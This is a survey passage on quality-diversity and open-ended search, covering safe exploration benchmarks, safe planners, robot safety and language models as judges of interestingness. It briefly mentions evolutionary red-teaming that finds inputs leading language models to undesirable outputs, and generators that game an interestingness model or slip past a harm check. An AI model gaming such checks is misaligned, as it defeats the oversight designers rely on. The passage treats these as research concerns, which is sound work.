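Height and weight are easy to measure, but a formula for how two pictures or stories differ is much harder to write. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learned the map's axes from people's comparisons of examples. The learned axes gave better results than axes derived from data without human input, and compared well with hand-made ones. They also made an image generator's output substantially more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method and reports that using its learned axes with MAP-Elites produced solutions that were more diverse by human standards. With both methods, the designer does not have to write the axes down, but the axes can only capture differences that people notice, so a hidden defect would still be missing from the map.

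In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a language model writes variations of stored texts, scores their quality and assigns them to niches. The researchers tested this on opinion pieces and on short stories sorted by genre or type of ending. Human raters broadly agreed with the model's judgements. The raters did not know which method had produced each text, but they were the paper's co-authors and selected colleagues. A model that both writes and judges may also miss faults that are common in its own writing.

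Later work used such maps to look for unwanted outcomes. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) tested a program trained to play simulated football. For each of 160 areas of the pitch, the method searches for situations with the ball in that area where the program does much worse than another player would. Samvelyan also used evolutionary search to find many different inputs that lead language models to produce undesirable outputs. Developers used this second method to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Variety matters here because a tester learns little from finding the same weakness a hundred times. But the tester wants to fill the forbidden niches, and must be able to do so without causing harm.

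### Selective discovery and its two benchmarks

Ecoffet and colleagues considered the opposite task, selective discovery. They asked how often a search can avoid the forbidden outcomes, and how many resources it needs to do so with a given level of confidence.

Their main proposal uses the Innovation Engine, a system that Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015 to automate the kind of creative selection that people performed on Picbreeder. The system combines MAP-Elites with a neural network trained to recognise images. Each category the network recognises is a niche, and the quality of an image is the network's confidence that it belongs there. An earlier set-up, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), had 1,000 niches, from dog breeds to household objects. The network scores every image for every category, and the algorithm keeps the best image found for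 each category.

In the proposed benchmark, the algorithm receives lists of wanted and unwanted niches. It must fill the wanted niches with high-scoring images without ever discovering a high-scoring image for an unwanted niche. The designer influences the search by choosing which stored images reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it might help to consider how niches are related in meaning. If rifles are forbidden, for instance, it might be wise to breed less from images that resemble other guns.

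The simpler benchmark uses novelty search. The algorithm has to discover as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. This rule is stricter than the image benchmark's, which allows a vague shape that scores 5% as a rifle, because even one slight crash counts as a failure. The image benchmark is a better model for a technology that is dangerous only when it works well, while the wall benchmark is closer to experiments in which the test itself can do damage.

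The image benchmark also depends on the network's classifications. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolution produced images that people could not recognise but that a network classified with high confidence. A search could therefore fill a wanted niche with meaningless patterns, or fail because of a pattern that looks nothing like a rifle. An image that did look like a rifle would count as safe if the network did not recognise it.

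There appear to be no published results for either benchmark, although researchers have worked on related problems in robotics.

### Five niches in a row

An example shows why the difference between the two rules matters. Suppose five niches, A to E, lie in a row, and a changed copy of a solution lands in the same niche as the original or an adjacent one. The search starts in A, E is wanted, and C is forbidden.

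If the algorithm discards everything that lands in C, it can fill only A and B. D and E may hold excellent, harmless solutions, but every route to them passes through C.

Under the rule of the image benchmark, the algorithm may keep a poor solution in C and breed from it. Suppose that each copy of this solution has a 10% chance of landing in D and a 1% chance of being a high-scoring solution for C, and that the other copies make no difference. The chance of reaching D before a violation is then

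0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

If a dangerous copy is as likely as a useful one, the chance falls to 50%. MAP-Elites' standard replacement rule would increase the danger, because it replaces a poor occupant of C with a better one, whose copies are probably better too. A safer version would leave the poor occupant in place and stop breeding from it once D is filled. Some risk would remain, because copies from B and D can also land in C.

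A detour avoids breeding from C. Suppose that a sixth niche, F, borders both B and D, and that the steps from B to F and from F to D each succeed in 2% of attempts. The detour takes 100 evaluations on average, while two steps through C, at 10% each, would take 20. The designer also needs a map that includes F, which may mean adding another feature.

Real maps are usually less restrictive than a single row. Mouret and Clune found that many good solutions had parents a medium distance away, so a search can sometimes jump over a forbidden niche. A map with several axes also has more routes around the niche. A long list of forbidden niches could still block every route, and the winding ancestries in Mouret and Clune's experiment suggest that useful routes may cross much of the map.

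But the detour does not meet the stricter benchmark, because the algorithm still has to test a copy from B to find out whether it landed in F or C. To avoid the test, the algorithm has to predict where a candidate will land.

### Screening candidates in a learned model

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) makes such predictions with a model trained on records of the real system. The model predicts how each action will change the system's state. Before every real action, a planner tries out 100 small controllers inside the model, each for ten steps. The planner called Safe MAP-Elites sorts them into a map of 50 by 50 niches. In each niche it keeps the controller with the lowest predicted safety cost and uses reward only to break ties. Only controllers with no predicted violations may reproduce, and if there are too few, the planner adds random new ones. The system then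 carries out the first action of the best plan and plans again.

Paolo and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a pendulum had to swing upright without passing through a forbidden range of angles. In the second, a pendulum with two joints, called Acrobot, earned more reward the higher its tip rose, but everything above a certain height was unsafe. The table also includes safe random search, a simpler planner that screens random action sequences in the same model.

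| Task | Planner | Time in the unsafe region | Mean reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Plain MAP-Elites | 3.01% | −2.53 |
| Pendulum | Safe MAP-Elites | 0.63% | −2.20 |
| Pendulum | Safe random search | 0.35% | −2.09 |
| Acrobot | Plain MAP-Elites | 25.6% | 2.12 |
| Acrobot | Safe MAP-Elites | 1.1% | 1.64 |
| Acrobot | Safe random search | 1.1% | 1.35 |

On Acrobot, where the highest rewards lie in the forbidden region, planning safely reduced the reward by about 23%. On the pendulum, the safe planners earned more than the unsafe one. Paolo and colleagues think that the forbidden angles roughly halved the space to be searched and pushed the planners towards the better side, much as the outer walls helped novelty search in the maze. The safe planners visited fewer of the pendulum's possible states than plain MAP-Elites did, so they lost some variety.

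Most of the safety seems to come from the screening, not the map, since safe random search spent no more time in the unsafe region. The map helped find better rewards on the harder task. Paolo and colleagues also tried a version that could breed from controllers with predicted violations if they traded off safety and reward well. This is like allowing poor solutions in C, except that the violations happen only inside the model. This version made little difference on Acrobot, with a reward of 1.65 and 1.42% of the time spent in the unsafe region. But there is no sign that the unsafe region cut off good solutions in that task, the way C does in the row of niches.

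None of the planners would pass a benchmark that allows no violations. An Acrobot episode has 200 steps, so 1.1% is about two unsafe steps per episode. The first episode has no screening, because the system acts at random to collect the data the model needs. Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model could easily lead the system into danger.

The work closest to the wall benchmark uses a real six-legged robot. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022), the robot builds a varied collection of movements in a restricted area, trying only those that a learned model predicts to be safe and useful. In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023), if a prediction fails and the robot enters a zone marked as unsafe, it stops experimenting and uses a movement from its collection to get back. Variety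 contributes to safety here because a robot that can move in many ways is more likely to have a way out.

*SafeAPT* (2022) does more of the risky testing in simulation. It first uses MAP-Elites to build a collection of controllers that are as safe as possible under many simulated conditions, such as different amounts of friction. Trials on the real robot then correct the safety estimates, and the algorithm uses the corrected estimates to choose what to try next. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) checks for safety later. Its algorithm never adds an unsafe skill to the robot's collection, but it checks states that the robot has already reached.

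These robots all start with a definition of what is unsafe, such as a zone on the floor. The algorithm in the image benchmark also receives its list of forbidden niches in advance. An open-ended search may produce something that no one has classified in advance, and someone then has to judge it.

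## Judgements of what is interesting: people and models as guides

People often recognise something as interesting even though they could not have described it beforehand. A search can use this ability by letting people choose which candidates reproduce. The designer doesn't need to write a rule or draw a map, because people judge each outcome after it appears.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, whose images an automated search later failed to recreate, worked this way. When users bred an image they liked, they could publish it, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. The surviving records cover 9,758 images published between 2008 and about 2016. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, more than 1,000 people took part.

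The site had no overall goal. Users might form goals during a session, as *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) notes, but long lineages passed through many people with different motives. Most images the encoding can produce are meaningless blobs, yet Kumar and colleagues report that users found thousands of interesting ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, who helped create the site, found one of them. He was breeding alien faces when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. He had not been trying to make a car, and the surprise gave him the idea for novelty search.

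Choosing by hand is slow, and people get tired. Half of the sessions on Picbreeder lasted 11 generations or fewer. The site could produce long lineages only because many users shared the work.

### Human choice combined with novelty search

In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) reduced the human work by leaving most of the exploration to novelty search. Their program shows the user the paths that 12 simulated robots took through a maze. The user selects the promising robots and chooses one of three operations. "Step" breeds the next 12 robots directly. "Novelty" runs novelty search in the background, starting from variations of the selected robots, until it has found at least 12 that behave differently from any seen so far. "Optimize" runs an ordinary objective-based search from the selected robots, which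 is useful once the goal is close.

Six volunteers who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved Lehman and Stanley's two mazes five times. The table compares the volunteers with 30 runs of each automated method by the average number of robots evaluated per solution.

| Method | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
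| Objective: distance to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Objective: waypoints along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |

Human guidance cut the number of evaluations by about 70% on the easier maze and 78% on the harder one, compared with novelty search alone. People made only about 30 choices per solution, and a run lasted five to seven minutes on average, including the time they spent deciding. They chose "Novelty" more often than the other operations.

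The volunteers could see the way through the maze, which might explain their advantage. Woolley and Stanley tested this with the waypoint method, which rewards robots for following the correct route. It still needed more than three times as many evaluations as the volunteers did. The researchers suggest that people also notice subtler signs, such as a robot making needless loops. Still, the volunteers knew where the robot had to go, and a path through a maze is easy to judge by eye. The experiment shows that people can guide a search to a known goal, which is easier than recognising the value of something nobody has thought of.

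Ecoffet and colleagues proposed testing whether such combinations also make the products of a search safer. But they warned that a search that depends on human input can become too expensive to run at scale, so they suggested training models of human preferences to guide open-ended search. Such models had already worked as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### OMNI

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model as a model of interestingness, meaning a trained model that replaces people in judging which new outcomes are worth pursuing. They argued that a language model has already absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, because people constantly write about what interests them.

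OMNI chooses which tasks a reinforcement-learning agent should practise:

1. The algorithm regularly tests the agent on each task and keeps two running averages of its success rate, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly.
2. The gap between the averages, after an adjustment that favours tasks with low success rates, measures learning progress. A large gap means that the agent is improving or forgetting, and the task gets more practice. Tasks that are too easy or impossible show no gap.
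3. A language model receives a description of the environment and a list of the tasks the agent already does well. It then predicts which other tasks people would find interesting.
4. The algorithm multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and converts all the weights into probabilities.

The language model is there because many learnable tasks are trivial. An agent that can collect three pieces of wood can make progress on collecting four, then five, without learning much. Suppose that ten tasks show equal learning progress, and nine of them are trivial variations. Without the filter, the agent spends 10% of its practice on the interesting task. With the filter, the share rises to

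1 / (1 + 9 × 0.001) ≈ 99%

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with learning progress alone and with uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often. Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. BabyAI, a simple grid world, had 1,364 tasks. AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, had unlimited possible tasks, and GPT-4 proposed new ones during training. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

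| Environment | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI did better even when the count included the boring tasks, which it rarely practised. But the researchers decided which tasks were boring, and they made them by changing the numbers in interesting tasks or, in further tests, by combining or renaming tasks. Most of the test was therefore about spotting repetition, which is easier than recognising a promising new idea. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult. OMNI's lead there may owe as much to the achievable tasks GPT-4 proposed as to GPT-4's judgements of what is interesting.

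Zhang and colleagues also expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a search optimises against it. A task generator trained to get high scores from the model might learn to produce tasks that bore people. Sheth and colleagues likewise treat misaligned measures of interestingness as a risk. Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the model with new human judgements as often as necessary, which would bring back some of the human work the model was meant to save.

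### OMNI-EPIC

In the original OMNI, the agent could only practise tasks within a world that the researchers supplied. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), language models also write the worlds. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, finds similar ones, and gives them to a language model, which proposes a new task that should be neither too easy nor too hard. A language model then writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt.

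Before any training, the system runs a second check, comparing the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discarding it if the model does not judge it interestingly different. This check is needed because the model that proposes tasks reads only a small part of the archive. If the task passes, an agent trains on it, starting from what another agent learned on a similar task. The system can revise a task that proves too hard, for example by removing obstacles. It stores both successes and failures, and both inform later proposals.

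To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues placed the tasks on a two-dimensional map and counted the cells that contained at least one task. Over three runs, in which they assumed that agents could learn every task, OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more cells than versions without the archive or without the judgements of interest. The judgements of interest therefore increased variety in this case, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second check, because the version without it also left out the request for interesting tasks. In one run with real training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed to learn 6, and the second check rejected only 1.

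Faldor and colleagues also report a steady increase in the number of new tasks that were both learnable and interesting. This is weaker evidence, since it relies on a language model's judgement of what is interesting. Even checking whether an agent had completed a task was difficult. The system did this with code written by a language model, and the results matched the judgements of 50 human participants 72.7% of the time.

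### Replacing Picbreeder's users with models

Earle and colleagues tested more directly whether models can stand in for people. They rebuilt Picbreeder and gave the users' role to vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. In each session, a model could start from scratch or continue from one of up to 100 published images. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published one result with a title. The researchers repeated each 2,000-session run with six random seeds.

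They measured the archive in three ways. Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread in a space where similar-looking images lie close together. Semantic coverage does the same for one-sentence descriptions of the images. Semantic recall measures how well the archive as a whole depicts 1,824 common objects. Higher is better for all three.

| Who chose | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
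|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Model, default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Model, with a quarter of its selections made at random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| Model with 100 personalities | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.089 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |

The default model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced recognisable objects almost as well as people did, but with hardly more variety than random choice. Its archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone shape. It also kept choosing the same images as starting points. Adding some randomness to its selections helped, but adding a lot made the images less recognisable.

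Personalities, which were short descriptions such as a preference for images that look like whirlpools, helped more. Each session drew one at random. With 1,000 personalities to draw from, semantic coverage was slightly higher than for people. That score is misleading, because noise-like patterns that were almost absent under other settings made up 10 to 20% of these archives. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to the images that misled a network in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. As in the coloured-creature worlds that had no criterion, outcomes of little value scored highly on a measure of variety.

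Other models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, although newer, got stuck producing mushroom-like shapes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite tended towards noise, and two Qwen3-VL models produced only noise. A longer memory did not reliably prevent such problems either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had access to its last ten turns, it published many nearly photorealistic soda cans.

The comparison has limits. Earle and colleagues instructed the models to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, a goal that Picbreeder never set for its users. They also fixed the length of each session, because models that could choose when to stop published one minor variation after another. There is only one human archive to compare with. Still, the results suggest that a model can identify good images and yet be a poor guide for a search, because it makes much the same choice every time.

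### Which theorems mathematicians single out

In mathematics, researchers can compare a model's judgement with choices that experts have already made. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied Mathlib, the main mathematics library for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Mathlib's contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file. Other theorems appear on curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems, or have their own names.

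Gangloff showed a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, only the statement of each theorem and asked it to rate how significant mathematicians would consider the theorem. For comparison, a simple statistical model combined measurable features such as the length of the proof, the number of earlier results it builds on and the range of subfields it uses. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a theorem mathematicians singled out ranks above one they did not, when both are chosen at random. A random ranking has an expected score of 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

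| Ranking | Marked as main results | On curated lists | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Measurable features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Both together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features had an advantage here because they included information about the proof. When the language model could also read the proof, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them on the lists. The language model also did better than the features on ordinary papers, which leave many steps and dependencies unstated. Its success does not seem to come from having memorized the papers, since it did no worse on those that appeared after its release.

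Gangloff also measured how far the three groups agree. One set of weights for the features, shared by all groups, gave an AUROC of 0.758 on the marked results, while weights fitted to that group alone gave 0.783. The shared weights therefore kept

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%

of the signal above chance. They kept 99% for the lists and 98% for the named theorems. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these were small by comparison. This supports using one model for a whole field, although everyone in the study was a mathematician, and people may single out a theorem for other reasons, such as its value in teaching.

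In *A Matter of Interest*, Tenenbaum, Jamnik and colleagues (2025) found that many language models broadly agreed with people about which mathematics problems are interesting. But the models largely failed to reproduce the spread of people's ratings, and their judgements matched people's reasons only weakly. The language model in Gangloff's study was also less reliable at choosing between similar options, which a search that produces endless variations needs to do. When asked to pick a real theorem from a group that included duller variants of it, the model succeeded in 45% of cases, compared with 26% for a random choice.

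### Whether human interest is the right guide

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) accept that OMNI works in practice but question how far the approach can go. A language model predicts what people would want to learn next, but machines learn differently from people and know different things, so what helps a person learn need not help a machine. Human judgement may also be a poor guide in fields that people have not yet explored.

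They prefer to define interest by compression progress, which measures how much a discovery shortens the description of everything the learner knows. That description includes the learner's model and the details the model does not explain. If a discovery lengthens the model from 200 bits to 250 but shortens the description of the unexplained details from 800 bits to 600, the progress is 150 bits. Random noise produces no compression progress, even when it looks new.

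A search has to estimate progress before spending effort, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber study when this is possible. They prove that, in their theoretical setting, expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. Their experiments with very simple kinds of computer program support the result, but they did not test it on an agent choosing what to learn.

The OMNI experiments partly answer the objection. Learning progress alone already measures what helps the machine, yet adding human judgement helped the agent learn more tasks, including boring ones. OMNI also keeps learning progress as a separate requirement, so a task that interests people but teaches the agent nothing gets little practice. Most designers also want a search to produce things that people can use, and a search that follows only its own learning progress might learn a great deal that is of no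 value to anyone. The objection is stronger for a system that has moved well beyond human knowledge, because neither people nor models trained on their writing have much relevant experience there.

### Interesting and permitted

A model of interestingness captures what people want from a search but not what they want to forbid. Ecoffet and colleagues compare open-ended search to a society in which scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. Such a society might progress quickly, but it might also discover more effective biological or nuclear weapons. A new way to make a disease spread could be original, surprising and important for later research. An accurate model of scientific interest would rate it highly, so making the model more accurate would not solve the problem.

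People who choose directly can judge both interest and safety, since they can refuse to breed from something that looks dangerous, but only after the search has produced it and only if they recognise the danger. A language model might also mark down a harmful discovery, because OMNI's prompt favours tasks that are worthwhile as well as new. But the model would then be weighing novelty against harm in a single judgement of interest, and enough novelty could outweigh the harm.

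OMNI reduces the weight of boring tasks, but doing the same to forbidden tasks would not ban them. If 1,000 forbidden tasks and one permitted task showed equal learning progress, a factor of 0.001 would still leave the agent spending half its practice on forbidden tasks. A ban would work better in OMNI-EPIC's second check, which discards a task before any agent trains on it. Designers could add a separate question about harm there. This would come close to selective discovery if the model could recognise the danger from the description and the code. Even a check that caught 99% of forbidden proposals would let some through, and a generator trained to pass the check would probably produce more that it missed.

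For now, OMNI-EPIC can only create tasks inside one physics simulator, which limits the harm a bad task could do. Faldor and colleagues want later versions to write any code, and to download and modify other software. This would greatly widen the range of tasks, but it would also remove the simulator's limit on harm, which the model of interestingness cannot replace.
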